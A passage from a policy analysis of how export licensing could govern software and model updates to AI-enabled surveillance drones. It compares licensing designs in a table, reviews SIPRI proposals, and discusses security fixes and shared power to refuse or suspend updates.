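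Reports take little time to process. Suppose 200 companies each update five products every month, or 12,000 updates a year. At ten minutes each, reading the reports would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one official's working year. Full licence reviews at ten hours each would take 120,000 hours, a year's work for about 70 officials.

The records would be most useful after something went wrong. If one of the border guard's drones crashed in a war zone, its serial number would show who had bought it, and its software version would show roughly when it was last updated. Investigators could then tell whether the company had kept updating the drones after the army borrowed them.

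But officials would learn about the launcher model only after the border guard had it, too late to block it, unless the rules required advance notice of certain kinds of change. The border guard might also object to a foreign government collecting a detailed history of its equipment, which would interest that government's intelligence service.

### End-use controls alone

A government could license how a system is used, without measuring its capability. As long as the border guard used the drones to watch the border, the company could send any patch, key or model. This is attractive for general-purpose AI, which is hardest to classify, and it would save the company the cost of testing every version.

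The company would instead have to know its customers well, which is expensive for a small firm with buyers in 30 countries. Authorities would need intelligence on thousands of foreign users. Cautious exporters would probably refuse some honest buyers in countries with a bad reputation, because vetting those buyers would cost more than the sale is worth.

The border guard might use the drones properly for five years and then lend them to the army. By then, updates could have made them far more dangerous than anything officials would have approved. The control would stop only later deliveries.

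The table shows what would happen to the border guard's drones under each design if a government used nothing else.

| Event | Range licence | Hardware rating | Reporting duty | End-use controls alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that helps in rain | Allowed if scores stay in range | Allowed | Allowed and recorded | Allowed |
| Key for the fast camera | New application | Allowed, as officials assumed a fast camera | Allowed and recorded | Allowed |
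| Model that finds launchers | New application | Nothing to measure | Recorded, perhaps too late | Allowed unless the company knows of a forbidden use |
| Border guard retrains the model | Missed, unless the tests allowed for it | Missed | Missed | Matters only if the use is forbidden |
| Hosted model improves every week | Covered if the licence includes the service | Nothing to measure | Recorded | Allowed for a permitted use |
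| Army borrows the drones | Further updates stop if the licence forbids lending and officials find out | Missed | Perhaps visible in update records | Further updates stop if the company finds out |

For a specialised product like the drone, a range licence with a reporting duty looks best, because the reports would let officials check that the company was staying within the licensed range. Hardware ratings are worth keeping for physical quantities such as flight range. For general-purpose models, end-use controls are probably the only design that wouldn't overwhelm the licensing office with applications, though they are a poor way to detect misuse.

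### SIPRI's proposals

Brockmann's 2026 paper for SIPRI ends with four suggestions for controlling AI. Each would help with part of the drone's case, though none deals specifically with updates.

The easiest option is for governments to explain when a model or data set counts as "required" technology or as "specially designed or modified" software. Any national office could do this without waiting for the others. The FDA's 2025 guidance includes a decision flowchart and worked examples (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), and export offices could publish something similar. Their examples might include the general vehicle model that happens to recognise launchers.

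Brockmann also wants states to name the uses of AI that should trigger controls, and suggests fully autonomous weapons as a candidate for especially strict treatment. If states named that use, the drone company's staff could check whether an update let the drone choose and attack targets without a person. The control would not cover a model that only labels launchers for a human operator.

The third suggestion is to add specific AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, with technical parameters. A numerical parameter would be an obvious ceiling for a range licence, though it would soon need changing. Russia's veto at Wassenaar makes the EU list the likelier place for such entries. American interest in the regimes has also declined, according to Bromley and Maletta's June 2026 paper for SIPRI, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted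 its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

Finally, Brockmann suggests extending military end-use controls to certain high-risk destinations and users, including where AI might contribute to grave violations of human rights. Of the options here, this would do the most to address the border guard's loan to the army, because the present EU rule applies only to countries under an arms embargo. But Bromley and Maletta warn that widespread controls aimed at particular states could undermine the regimes, whose rules are meant to apply to every country alike. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing their criteria for high-risk users and applying them to friendly countries too.

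### Security fixes

Any licensing system that lets officials stop updates must still let bug fixes through. American rules exempt fixes, and for a year the temporary Huawei licence allowed them while forbidding new functions. However, companies often put fixes and new features in the same file. If a buyer may not have the features, the company has to add the fixes to an older version and test them separately. Testing ten fixes a year on five old versions, at three days per fix on each version, takes 150 working days. With two old versions it takes 60, so it would help if licensing offices kept the number of different capability ranges small.

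The drone company can save more by keeping the model in a separate file from the radio and flight-control software. Most security flaws are in the ordinary software, and the company can repair them without changing what the drone recognises.

Some flaws are in the model itself. Suppose smugglers discover that painting a certain pattern on a lorry's roof makes the model miss the lorry. The company can retrain the model to ignore the pattern, but the new version may also be better at finding camouflaged army lorries. A range licence handles this fairly well, because the company can release the update if the model's scores stay under the licence's ceiling.

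Withholding a security fix can leave a customer worse off than if the company had never written it, because once other customers have the patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The border guard might also suspect that a government that blocked the fix wanted to use the flaw itself. Threatening to withhold fixes gives governments little leverage anyway, so the original licence should cover security fixes for the whole of the drone's working life, and officials shouldn't be able to withdraw that part except for stolen or smuggled drones.

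### Who may refuse an update

The drone company can act fastest, as Paragon did in Italy, and knows its product best. But it wants to make sales and has no intelligence service. If it refuses an update for a bad reason, the border guard may be able to do nothing except sue in a foreign court.

A government has better information about armies and smugglers, and voters and courts can hold it to account, at least at home. It also has other business with the buyer's country, which is how chip-design software became part of the rare-earths dispute of 2025. Bromley and Maletta argue that using export controls to bargain over other issues erodes the trust those controls depend on. If the government alone holds the power, buyers will expect the government to use it this way.

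Sharing power over updates among several parties, for example by requiring more than one signature, makes abuse harder but decisions slower. Not every kind of update seems to need it. The company and its government could each be allowed to refuse a new capability, since the border guard would still have the drone it bought, but neither should be allowed to refuse a security fix.

Switching off something that already works, or letting its licence expire early, needs the strongest safeguards. A reasonable rule would require the company and the government to agree, give written reasons and accept review by a court or an independent panel. In an emergency, the government could suspend the drones without the company's agreement for, say, 14 days, after which they would work again unless the panel had confirmed the decision. The government would lose some leverage, and the buyer would need a say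 in choosing the panel's members. The company could also leave its source code and a spare signing key with a neutral body, so that the border guard could still get security fixes if the company went bankrupt. The neutral body would charge for this, and the key could be stolen from one more place.
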